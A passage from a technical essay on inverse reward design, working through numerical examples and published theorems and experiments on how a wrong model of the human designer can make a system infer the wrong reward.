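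It is hard to say whether real designers fall above or below such a threshold. If every invalid reward from the 30 experts counted as a D, a system that pooled their rewards would converge on A in the easiest layout, where 17% failed, and on B in the hardest, where 53% did. Counting them all as D certainly overstates the resemblance. These rates are also across people, and one person with a firm habit might write D every time. The experiment can't show whether anyone would, because each participant submitted only one reward.

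### What the assumed competence changes

Lowering β barely moves the threshold in this example, even though the original β overstated the designer's reliability.

| β | Threshold for q | One D multiplies the odds for B by | Consecutive Ds needed to overturn 9 to 1 for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.476 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.416 | 18.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.402 | 397 | 1 |

The threshold approaches 0.50 as β approaches 0, and 0.40 as β grows without limit. At large β, the designer is assumed to be almost perfect, so each proxy counts against a goal in proportion to the reward it would lose under that goal. Each D would lose 0.6 under goal A and each F would lose 0.4 under goal B, so the evidence against the two goals balances when 40% of the proxies are D.

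What β does change is the speed. The average evidence for B per design in this example works out as

β × (q − threshold)

so β magnifies whatever direction the designs already have. A designer who always writes D misleads the system at any positive β, though at β = 1 she needs five designs to do what one design does at β = 5. The price of the lower β is that good designs also teach the system less. At β = 1 a single F favours A by only 1.6 to 1.

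The system could also estimate β from the designs instead of fixing it in advance, which helps a little. If a designer wants A but writes D 45% of the time, a system with β fixed at 5 would conclude that she wants B. With β free, the system can fit her designs exactly by supposing that she wants A and has a β of about 0.33. But no positive β makes a person who wants A write D more than half the time, since the model always gives her better proxy the higher probability. Beyond 50%, goal B with a suitable β fits better, and the posterior again converges on the wrong goal.

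### Convergence under a wrong model

Statisticians have studied this behaviour in general since the 1960s. Their results use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis predicts data from some real process. If the real process produces outcome x with probability P₀(x) and the hypothesis gives it probability P(x), the divergence is

KL(P₀, P) = Σ P₀(x) × ln[P₀(x) / P(x)]

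The sum runs over all possible outcomes. It is zero when the hypothesis gives every outcome its real probability and positive otherwise. The average evidence per design for B over A equals A's divergence minus B's, so evidence accumulates in favour of the goal with the smaller divergence.

If a designer writes D 60% of the time, goal A's prediction of 4.7% has a divergence of 1.18 nats from her actual behavior, and goal B's prediction of 88.1% has a divergence of 0.25 nats. Both predictions are wrong, and a simple count of her designs would eventually show it. The posterior still converges on B, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. A posterior close to 100% therefore shows only that the alternatives predict worse, not that the favored goal is true.

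In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up on a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. Later work describes this set as the hypotheses, among those the prior allows, that best approximate the real process in the Kullback-Leibler sense. The set may contain more than one hypothesis, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges within it. Something similar happens in the two-goal example if the designer writes D at exactly the threshold rate. Neither goal then has an advantage, so the log odds wander without limit, and the system is at times almost certain of A and at other times almost certain of B. In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) studied when the posterior does converge to a single point, and found that it does so for exponential models under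 mild assumptions.

For much larger sets of hypotheses, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the closest hypothesis and calculated how fast. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The smallest divergence is finite, and so is the average likelihood ratio between any hypothesis and the closest one.
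- The prior puts enough probability near the closest hypothesis.
- The set of hypotheses is not too complex for the amount of data, which the theorem expresses as a bound on its entropy.

The two-goal example meets all of these conditions if the designer's choices are independent. It has only two hypotheses, each starts with a positive probability, and each gives every proxy a positive probability.

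A wrong model can still lead to the right answer. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, a statistician who fits a curve to noisy data can recover the right curve even if she wrongly assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. If the noise instead pushed every measurement up by two units, her curve would be two units too high, however much data she collected. A designer who errs at 20% instead of 4.7% is like the first case, and one who errs at 60% is like the second.

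### When the designs are not independent

Designers often start a new reward by editing an old one, which breaks the assumption of independence. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extended the convergence results to dependent observations. His version uses a divergence rate, which is the average divergence per observation in the long run. Under his conditions, the posterior density of a hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a speed equal to its divergence rate minus the lowest divergence rate available. With rates of 1.18 for A and 0.25 for B, the odds for A shrink by a factor of about 2.5 with every design.

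Shalizi found these results through an analogy with natural selection, in which hypotheses are competing organisms and likelihood is their fitness. Selection favours the fittest organism present, even if a fitter one is possible. He also cautions that conditions on the prior alone don't seem to guarantee convergence when the model is wrong. The prior has to suit the process that produces the data.

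Reusing a reward can also turn a random mistake into a patterned one. Suppose a designer chooses her first reward with exactly the error probabilities the model assumes, then reuses it for every later environment. In 4.7% of cases her first reward is a D, so all the others are too, and the system converges on B because it counts each copy as separate evidence.

The problem most directly affects the method in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, which relies on independent proxies. The paper also tests a variant in which the designer writes a single reward for all the environments together, but the formula treats that reward as a separate choice in each environment. With five environments like the one in the example, a single choice of D would count five times and favour B by about 2.2 million to 1.

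The method nevertheless worked well with real people. On average, participants who wrote a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time than those who wrote one for all of them, and the resulting plans lost 70% less true reward in new environments. But the experiments limited the opportunity for patterned errors, because the researchers showed participants the path the robot should take and asked them to adjust the weights until the weights produced it. In the robot-arm study, participants could also see the path that a planner chose for each setting. A myopic designer who sees the agent stand at the water has an obvious reason to try again. The researchers list giving participants the path as a limitation, because designers normally have to work out what the robot should do.

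### A richer set of goals

It may seem that B wins only because the system has so few goals to choose from. More goals can improve the predictions without improving the answer. Suppose the system also considers blends that give weight λ to the share of time not thirsty and weight 1 − λ to the share of time fed. Under any blend F scores 0.6, and D scores λ. With β = 5, the probability of D is

P(D | λ) = 1 / [1 + exp(5 × (0.6 − λ))]

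For the designer who writes D 60% of the time, the blend with λ = 0.68 also predicts 60%. Its divergence is therefore zero, and the count of designs that exposed the error before would no longer reveal it. But 68% of the inferred goal is about thirst, which she doesn't care about for its own sake. Since D scores 0.68 and F scores 0.6, an agent with this goal keeps drinking forever.

The threshold is also less reassuring once blends are allowed. A designer who wrote D 20% of the time did no lasting harm with only two goals, but with blends the same designer leads the system to settle on λ = 0.32. The agent still prefers F in this environment, but about a third of its goal is wrong, which could matter in an environment with different choices. Any rate of D above 4.7% shifts some weight to thirst. How large such errors can get is a question for general theorems on sensitivity to the designer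 model.

### Procrastination

The same thing happens when a system learns from behaviour instead of written rewards. In a post for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans simulate inverse reinforcement learning on a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working reduces her total reward by 1 unit, and finishing adds an unknown amount that is slightly smaller the later she finishes. She waits until the last day, although a rational person would do the task on the first day or never.

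One of their two models assumes that she is optimal apart from random noise of unknown size. Under this model, each day she waits raises the probability that she doesn't care about the paper, and after six days there is a very high probability that the reward is worth less to her than the work. On the last day she does the work, and the estimate of the reward's value to her returns almost to where it started. High noise is now the best explanation for the whole sequence, because a noise-free person would never have waited and then worked.

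The other model allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to weigh immediate effort so heavily that starting tomorrow always seems better. Under this model, the inferred probability that she doesn't care never becomes high.

Her last-day effort only partly corrects the noisy-optimal model. After nine days of observations, the model has about as much information as it had at the start, and if the observations had stopped on day eight, its conclusion would have been wrong. The correction also depends on the model being free to revise its estimate of the noise. In the two-goal example with β fixed at 5, a designer who writes F after three Ds lowers the odds for B only from 712:1 to about 89:1.

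Some patterns never produce a contradiction this clear. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A system that accounts for her plan could do better, but a few small errors about the details would bring its accuracy below 99%. The wrong account of her values would then predict her behaviour better, and more observations of the same kind would strengthen it. Steinhardt and Evans grant that finer details of how she works might reveal the plan, but they point to language modelling, where simple models of word sequences had long predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure.

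### Many comparisons

Written rewards are scarce, but other kinds of human feedback are plentiful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models, annotators compare pairs of answers and the system fits a reward function to their choices. The usual formula has the same form as the designer model with two options, so the probability of choosing one answer over the other depends on β times the difference in their rewards. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from the true reward as uniform random noise, although people make errors in known directions. In the Linda problem, for example, most people judge it more likely that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller.

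Horter and colleagues built training data in which simulated annotators prefer the biased answer to the correct one three times out of four. With these labels, the best-fitting reward puts the biased answer ahead by ln 3 / β, or about 1.1 / β. A smaller β makes this gap larger, since the reward has to account for the same 75% of choices. Ten times as many labels would only make the estimate of the gap more precise. Horter and colleagues instead fix the model of the annotator by lowering β only for the comparisons that look biased. The 75% rate is an assumption of the simulation, so it doesn't show how often real annotators prefer the biased answer.

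The system's current inferences can also affect the evidence it gets next, because a designer may watch the robot and then revise her reward. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses this kind of feedback loop for an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options and has two wrong models of their rewards. In each round, the agent draws one model at random from its posterior and acts as if it were correct. If the same option is best under both models, the posterior concentrates on the model that better fits the evidence. If acting on each model produces data that support it, the posterior settles on one of them, and chance early on determines which. If acting on each model produces data that undermine it, the posterior never converges.

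Nobody seems to have applied this analysis to reward design, but both kinds of loop are easy to imagine there. A designer who sees a fully trained agent drink forever will probably rewrite the reward, which is evidence against B, while one who sees only a half-trained agent may be satisfied and write another D.

### A single proxy

Most uses of inverse reward design, including the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, involve only one proxy, so results about the long run have little bearing on them. The harm then comes from a single likelihood ratio, which is 18.6 to 1 against A in the example. The system would have to start out at least 95% sure of A for A to remain the more likely goal after one D.

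The damage the ratio does depends on how the system plans. After one D, with the original 9 to 1 prior, the probability of B is 67%. A planner that maximises expected reward gives D a score of 0.67 and F a score of 0.6, so it drinks for ever after a single mistaken design. A planner that maximises the worst case over ten sampled goals chooses F if at least one of the ten is A, because D scores 0 under A. There is only a 2% chance that all ten are B, so this planner almost always does better.

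This protection shrinks as the posterior becomes more confident. After three Ds, the chance that all ten samples are B is about 99%, and the cautious planner drinks for ever too. A high β can remove much of this protection after only one design. At β = 10, a single D makes the odds 44 to 1 in favour of B, and all ten samples miss the designer's real goal about 80% of the time. At β = 1, the same design makes the odds about 5 to 1 in favour of A.

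## What happens when the designer overlooks a feature or an option?

A myopic designer considers the relevant facts but weighs them badly. Other designers leave something out, and the effect on the inference depends on why. Inverse reward design works well if what they left out never came up in the training environment. It can go badly wrong if the feature was present but the designer didn't notice it, if the system can't represent the feature, or if the system is mistaken about which alternatives the designer considered.

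### A feature that training never tested

In the standard example, training contained no lava, so Alice's proxy leaves the system unsure what weight to give lava, and worst-case planning keeps the robot away from it.

The feature doesn't have to be absent for this to work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every path's feature totals doesn't change the posterior. Suppose the only way out of the robot's charging bay crosses a doormat. Every path in training crosses it once, whichever proxy Alice writes, so her choice is no evidence of what she thinks about doormats. The system learns about a feature only if different proxies would have produced different amounts of it. A robot that only kept a list of things it had encountered in training would count doormats as approved, even though Alice had no way to keep it off them.

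Similarly, when features always occur together, like the readings of the two Lavaland sensors, the evidence determines only the sum of their weights.

### A feature the designer did not notice

Suppose a robot has to carry tea across a room. The short path reduces the reward by 2 and breaks a vase, while the long path reduces it by 4 and leaves the vase intact. Breaking the vase reduces the reward by a further 5 if the designer cares about vases.

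| | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if vases don't matter | −2 | −4 |
| Reward if vases matter | −7 | −4 |

Let the designer have one proxy for each path, and set β to 1. The probability that she writes the short-path proxy is then

P(short | vases don't matter) = exp(−2) / [exp(−2) + exp(−4)] = 0.881

P(short | vases matter) = exp(−7) / [exp(−7) + exp(−4)] = 0.047

Now suppose the designer cares about vases but was timing the robot and never looked at the vase. She writes the short-path proxy, and the system takes it as evidence of 18.6 to 1 that vases don't matter, the same odds as after one mistake by the myopic designer. If the training room had contained no vase, the proxy would have been equally likely under both goals, and the system would have learned nothing about vases.

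Caution gives much less protection here than it does with lava. The probability that vases matter falls from 50% to about 5%. A worst-case planner that samples ten rewards then has a 59% chance of drawing none in which vases matter. If that happens, it takes the short path and breaks the vase. After training in a room without a vase, the chance of drawing none is 0.1%.

The false evidence also gets stronger as the overlooked harm gets worse. If breaking the vase lowers the true reward by 10 instead of 5, the odds that it doesn't matter rise to about 2,600 to 1, and with a penalty of 50 they exceed 10²⁰ to 1. Under the designer model, she compared the full true reward of both paths, and someone who did that would be very unlikely to accept such a large penalty. That reasoning is sound if she saw the vase, but here she overlooked it.

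How often the feature occurs in training also matters. If the designer judged her proxies by their average result over 20 rooms and only one room had a vase, breaking it would lower the short path's average reward by only 0.25. The odds against vases would then be 1.03 to 1, or 2.3 to 1 if breaking the vase lowered the reward by 50. A rare feature therefore has almost the same effect as an absent one unless the harm is very large.

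Part of the trouble is that β describes the designer's competence as a whole. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use a separate β for each feature. They study people who teach a robot by demonstration, such as someone who guides it across a table with a cup of coffee. She keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. From this alone, the robot can't tell whether she doesn't mind about the laptop or couldn't control everything at once. In their model, the probability of a demonstrated path is

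P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp[β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂φ₂(ξ) + …]

where each β measures how consistently the person attends to that feature. If the β for the laptop is zero, its weight drops out of the calculation, just as the lava weight does when there is no lava. A system that knew what the designer had failed to notice could therefore treat it as if it had been absent from training, and its posterior would stay wide.

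The system doesn't know whether the designer overlooked a feature, but it can allow for the possibility. In the vase example, suppose it gives a 10% chance that the designer overlooked the vase and chose as if vases didn't matter. The odds against vases mattering then fall from 18.6 to 1 to about 6.7 to 1. They can't exceed 10 to 1, however much a vase is worth, because an oversight explains the proxy equally well at any value.

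Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. A feature that people control carefully should vary little. A language model first picks out the features relevant to the task, and the robot then compares the variation it sees with simulations in which a robot either did or did not optimise the feature. Wide variation could mean that people overlooked the feature or that they don't care about it, so the robot says which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than they did without guidance or after only watching the robot.

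A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with easier questions. The robot keeps what it learned about well-controlled features, returns to a flat belief about neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. It then shows the person two paths and asks which is better. In simulation, this beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The simulated teachers neglected features in exactly the way the model assumes, with a β of zero, which favours the method. A user study found that both the revised beliefs and the explanations improved the inferred reward.

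The spread of behaviour across designs probably would not reveal the unnoticed vase. A designer usually writes only one proxy, which gives no spread. Even if she wrote several, each might send the robot down the short path, where it would break exactly one vase. The number of broken vases would then be the same for every proxy, and the system would infer that she had controlled it carefully.

### A feature the system cannot represent

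So far, at least one candidate reward has given vases their proper value. Sometimes no candidate matches what the designer wants, as with the robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values. Suppose lava is pure red, grass is pure green and the target is yellow (red plus green). A linear reward must then give the target the sum of the scores for lava and grass. Alice wants lava and grass to have negative scores and the target a positive one, but no set of weights can do that because two negative scores can't add up to a positive one.

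A system's hypothesis space is the set of rewards it can consider. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tried to make a robot detect when this space is too small. Their robot estimates β together with the reward instead of using a fixed β. If a person's behaviour looks close to random under every candidate reward, the estimate of β is low for all of them, and the robot can stop and ask or ignore the input.

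Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's only features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right reward with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the robot spread its belief over all the candidate rewards at the lowest values of β, as intended.

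The check failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it well away from the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Others took a route that ignored the laptop, which lowered the robot's confidence when it considered all 12 demonstrations together. The robot also made the opposite error with a feature it could represent, the cup's distance from the table. It added up this distance over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration pushed the cup straight down and then moved it along just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like noise to the robot, and it needed several demonstrations to recognise that they cared about keeping the cup close to the table.

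Bobu and colleagues also tested corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it moves. The robot works out how the push changes its features and compares the push with the smallest one that would have changed them equally:

estimated β = k / [2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient push, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight the person is assumed to put on saving effort. If someone twists the cup upright and happens to lower it slightly, most of the push was unnecessary for lowering it, so the estimate is small. This suggests that the person wanted something other than to lower the cup.

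In a further study, 12 participants corrected either the height or the tilt of the cup, and the robot knew about the relevant feature in only half the tasks. When it didn't, its behaviour was significantly closer to what was intended if it estimated β than if it used a fixed β (p = 0.001). When it did, the difference was not significant. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes when the robot estimated β. But estimating β only kept the robot from drawing a false conclusion about height, and the robot still didn't learn to keep the cup upright.

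In inverse reward design, such a check could warn the system if Alice's proxy performed badly under every reward the system could represent. It would not warn the system about the vase, because "vases don't matter" explains the short-path proxy very well, so the estimated β would be high. The laptop error is similar, since the check works only if no wrong candidate happens to fit. Bobu and colleagues expect detecting such errors to get harder with larger hypothesis spaces, which are more likely to contain some explanation for any input. They add that a low β doesn't show whether the rewards or the model of the person is wrong.

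### An option the designer never considered

A system can also represent the right reward and still misread a choice because it compares the choice with the wrong alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of someone who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

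Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the options the robot assumes the person considered relate to those she did consider, and by whether she considered the best option. The best option is the one with the highest true reward for her across both sets. They leave out cases where she picks an option outside the robot's assumed set, because the robot would then detect that its assumption was wrong and could fall back on a safe policy.

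The simulations used four 20×20 grids with lava and a goal, with 24 trials for each class of error. A simulated person demonstrated the best path among the options available to her. The robot inferred a reward twice, once using her real options and once using the wrong ones, then planned with each result. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong set, so negative regret means the error helped.

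| Class | Options the robot assumes | Person considered the best one? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of hers and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of hers and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of hers and some extra | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of hers and some others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors were too small to change what the robot did. Three classes also had a mean close to zero. For A1 and A2, Freedman and colleagues prove that the errors cancel out on average under certain conditions. If the person would choose the same path from a small set and a larger one, any reward the robot loses by assuming the small set when the larger one is real equals the reward it gains from the reverse mistake. When both mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero, though a particular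 mistake can still do harm.

B3 is far worse, and a few extreme trials raised its mean. The largest regret was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2. In one example, the person has only two poor paths in mind and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava. The robot's set contains her choice and several shorter paths with less lava, but not the worse path she rejected. Of the paths the robot thinks she could have taken, hers is therefore the longest and crosses the most lava. The robot infers that she wants to stay out as long and cross as much lava as possible, which is the opposite of the truth. This can't happen in B2 if she had at least two options of different value, because the robot's set then includes a worse option that she rejected.

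Most of the sets were random, but one test used a bias that people might really have. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal. In this grid, the best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so she demonstrated a long path through lava instead. The robot assumed that she had rejected the lava-free path, and its regret was 0.666. This is a B2 error by the definitions above.

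Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume too many options rather than too few, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. B3's worst errors are so large that there is good reason to avoid it. The apparent benefit of A2 is much weaker evidence for the suggestion, because its average of −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 trials, is indistinguishable from zero. Assuming more options also wouldn't help the peanut buyer, whose robot erred because it assumed an option that she hadn't seen.

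Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations, so any lesson for written rewards is an inference. But *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the same formula for both, treating a demonstration or a proxy reward as a choice from a set. The probability of each choice depends on a sum over the whole set. In inverse reward design, that sum is the normalising constant Z(w), and an error about the designer's options enters the calculation through Z(w).

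In the vase example, suppose the designer cares about vases and considered two proxies. Both send the robot down the short path at a cost of 2, but one breaks a single vase and the other breaks two. She picks the first. If Z(w) contains these two proxies, her choice favours "vases matter" by about 2 to 1. If the system instead assumes that she compared the one-vase proxy with the long path, the same choice favours "vases don't matter" by 18.6 to 1. The two calculations differ only in the alternatives in Z(w). In Freedman and colleagues' terms, this mistake about the alternatives is a B3 error.

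The two approximations of Z(w) that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use make such a reversal less likely, because both assume that the designer considered a large set of options. The sampled version also includes the best behaviour for the candidate reward, which in effect assumes that the designer considered an ideal proxy for whatever she wanted. Real designers probably consider far fewer options. In the Hungry Thirsty study, participants tried an average of 4.1 rewards, though they may have thought of others. The likely error is therefore B2, in which the system treats options the designer never considered as ones she rejected.

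This makes the case similar to that of the unnoticed vase. A designer who doesn't think about vases won't think of a proxy that protects them. We can't tell from the short-path proxy alone whether she misjudged the long path or never considered it.

### The wrong training environment

The system also needs correct information about the environment in which the designer imagined or tested her proxy. An error here affects more of the calculation than an error about her options, because the system uses the assumed environment to compute the behaviour that every proxy would produce, including the one she chose.

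Suppose the designer tested her robot in an empty room, but the system's record of the room includes a vase. She writes the short-path proxy, and the system treats it as 18.6 to 1 evidence that vases don't matter, although there was no vase for her to overlook. The method handles absent features well, but the incorrect record makes her seem to have accepted this one.

The reverse error can also mislead the system. Here the room has a vase, and the designer notices it and writes the long-path proxy, but the system treats the room as empty. It therefore learns nothing about vases and attributes the detour to something else. If the long path runs over a carpet, a reward that gives 5 points for crossing the carpet explains her choice 8 times as well as one that ignores carpets. The system may then send the robot over carpets for no reason.

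Logging the simulator doesn't fully solve this problem, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the training environment as the one where the designer believes the robot will work, and her beliefs about it can be false. *Expectation Alignment* describes a supervisor with two switches, one that leads to a safe state and one that leads to an unsafe state. She confuses them and writes a reward for pressing the wrong one. If the system evaluates her proxy reward using the real wiring, it will infer that she wants the unsafe state. If it uses the wiring she had in mind, it can infer that she wants the safe state and press the other switch.

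This weakens the paper's claim that such beliefs rule out inverse reward design. In its example, rewards attach to actions and the agent can't act after it reaches an end state, so every possible reward is for pressing a switch. No such reward suits both wirings, but a true reward for ending up safe would, and the system could recover it if it knew about the confusion. Similarly, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that when a code reviewer misses a vulnerability, a system that knows her beliefs can sometimes still infer the right reward.

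*Expectation Alignment* also reports tests on five kinds of gridworld in which the person has a false picture of the map, for instance because she doesn't know about a movable walkway. Inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 of her expectations on average, depending on the map and its size. But the tests used a simplified version that did not compute a posterior over rewards. It gave a high reward to every state that all of her optimal policies would visit and a negative reward to every state that none of them would. Without a range of candidate rewards, this version had no basis for caution, so the result is weak evidence about the original method. The paper's own method satisfied all the expectations, but it could ask the person about individual states and was given her false map from the start.

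A system will seldom know exactly what the designer had in mind, so Tulli and colleagues give the agent a set of maps that the designer might believe in. On each map, the agent looks for places that every route to the goal must pass through. The designer may want the agent to visit such places without mentioning them. The agent therefore treats any place that is unavoidable on at least one map as something she may want, and asks her about these places if it can't include them all in its route.

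## How far can a slightly wrong designer model throw off the inferred reward?

The examples so far used made-up numbers, so they show that a wrong designer model can do harm but not how much to expect in general. Two lines of theory study this question for inverse reinforcement learning, where the system learns from behaviour, and their results seem to conflict. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan conclude in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model of a person usually leads to a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the reward. Both sets of theorems can hold for the same system because they measure error differently and allow different sets of rewards. Only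 some of the theorems carry over to inverse reward design.

### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues study a system that observes a person's actions and picks the reward under which those actions are most likely. One or more numbers, written θ, define the reward. They measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one, and the model error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's actual choices and the choices the system expects.

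Their Theorem 2 is the bad news. It applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. Take any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any ε above zero. There is then a possible person who differs from the model by less than ε in every state and under every reward, and whose most probable actions are the observed ones, but for whom

reward error > ½ × the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards

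The constant of one half is too high in some cases. If θ lies between 0 and 1 and the system infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25, so one quarter would be safer. The conclusion still holds, because the true reward in the proof can be any reward, including the one furthest from the estimate.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how this can happen. A person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and her reward is a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ), so she prefers low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The system assumes that she picks each number with probability proportional to exp(reward). This assumption is correct unless θ is below 0.001, in which case she is a billion times as likely to pick a number from one tiny interval as the system assumes.

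Suppose the interval surrounds 0.99 and is 10⁻¹² wide. Even with the billionfold boost, a person with θ near 0 picks a number in it only about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence is about 0.012 nats. But if she picks 0.99, the system infers that θ is close to 1, while under the correct model it would infer that θ is close to 0.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to affect exactly the action that the system observes. Their condition that this action is her most probable one is also weaker than it sounds. When actions are continuous, the most probable action and all those near it can together still have a very low probability.

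### When a small error stays small

Theorem 3 is the good news, but it requires strong log-concavity. Imagine plotting the log-probability of an observed action against θ. Under strong log-concavity, the curve has one peak and falls away from it at least as fast as a certain parabola. A constant c, which must be above zero, sets how steep the parabola is. The theorem is then

expected reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

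where the average is over the states the person visits.

With plenty of data, the reason is fairly simple. Under the wrong model, the true reward predicts her actions worse than a perfect model would, and the shortfall is exactly the divergence. No reward can predict better than a perfect model, so the best-fitting reward beats the true one by at most the divergence. Log-concavity means that the best-fitting reward beats any other by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. The squared distance between the best-fitting reward and the true one is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence. Hong and colleagues assume that both the person and the model are log-concave, but this argument only needs the model to be, so the people who build the system could check the assumption themselves.

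The two-goal example with blends lets us compare the bound with the actual error. The true λ, the weight on not being thirsty, is 0. With β = 5, the constant c is 1.13, the lowest value of 25 × p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the designer writes D, the proxy that makes the agent drink forever.

| Share of her designs that are D | Divergence (nats) | Inferred λ | Highest λ the bound allows |
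|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% (as the model assumes) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.024 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.148 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 1.18 | 0.68 | 1.44 |

The agent behaves correctly in this environment as long as λ is below 0.6. The bound therefore guarantees correct behaviour for a designer who writes D 20% of the time. For one who writes it 60% of the time, the bound is useless because λ can't exceed 1, and the bound doesn't rule out any value up to that. The bound that Hong and colleagues call linear is linear in the squared error, so the divergence has to fall to a quarter to halve the error the bound allows.

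Log-concavity can also fail, even when the person has no strange bias. Roughly, it requires that an action which has become less attractive as θ rises never becomes more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But the appendix also describes a 3×3 grid in which the probability of going up from the centre is proportional to exp(max(θ, 10 − θ)). Going up is the best move if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. When the person goes up, a low θ and a high θ explain the action equally well, so a small error in the model could move the estimate from one to the other.

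To use Theorem 3, one also needs to know how large the divergence is. Hong and colleagues bound it for two biases. The first is a false belief about where actions lead:

divergence ≤ 2 × |A| × R × Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward, γ is the discount factor, and Δ is the largest total difference, for any one action, between the outcome probabilities the person believes in and those the system assumes. The other bias is myopia, which they model as a discount factor γ′ that differs from the γ the system assumes:

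divergence ≤ 2 × |A| × R × |γ − γ′| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)]

Both bounds shrink to zero as the bias does, but they are very loose. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound for myopia is 500 nats. The designer who writes D 60% of the time has a divergence of only 1.18.

### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

The experiments give a better idea of how large the errors are likely to be. In the first set, Hong and colleagues simulated people on 8×4 grids with walls, lava, a goal and a waypoint. Reaching the goal was worth 3 and reaching the waypoint 1, and 30% of moves went in a direction the person didn't intend. The system was given everything except the value of the goal, which it chose from 64 candidates between 1 and 4, assuming the person was noisily optimal.

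Some simulated people underestimated the 30%, so they were too confident of getting past the lava and headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safer. Others had a discount factor below the true 0.98 and settled for the waypoint too readily. In all three layouts, a stronger bias increased both the divergence and the error in the inferred value, but the error rose less than proportionally with the divergence.

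The second set used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a lander onto a pad. The system had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations of play. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their thrusters or hadn't finished learning the game. The results followed the same pattern.

Ten real people then played a version with simpler controls. They generally didn't allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players' pooled data and treated it as the true human behaviour. They shifted the system's model of the player in steps from near-optimal play towards this policy. The reward error fell as the model improved, and no small model error produced a very large reward error.

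These results count against the idea that ordinary human mistakes act like the adversarial quirk in Theorem 2. They are weaker evidence about rewards with several features, because the system inferred only one number each time and so could not mistake one feature for another. The robot in the study by Bobu and colleagues made that kind of mistake when it took people's concern for their own bodies as concern for the laptop. The experiments also measured whether the two errors rise together, which does not directly test log-concavity.

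### Different rewards, same behaviour

Skalse and Abate object to measuring reward error by ordinary distance. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, but the result can be far from the original. A reward with very small values is close to its own negative, even though the two lead to opposite behaviour.

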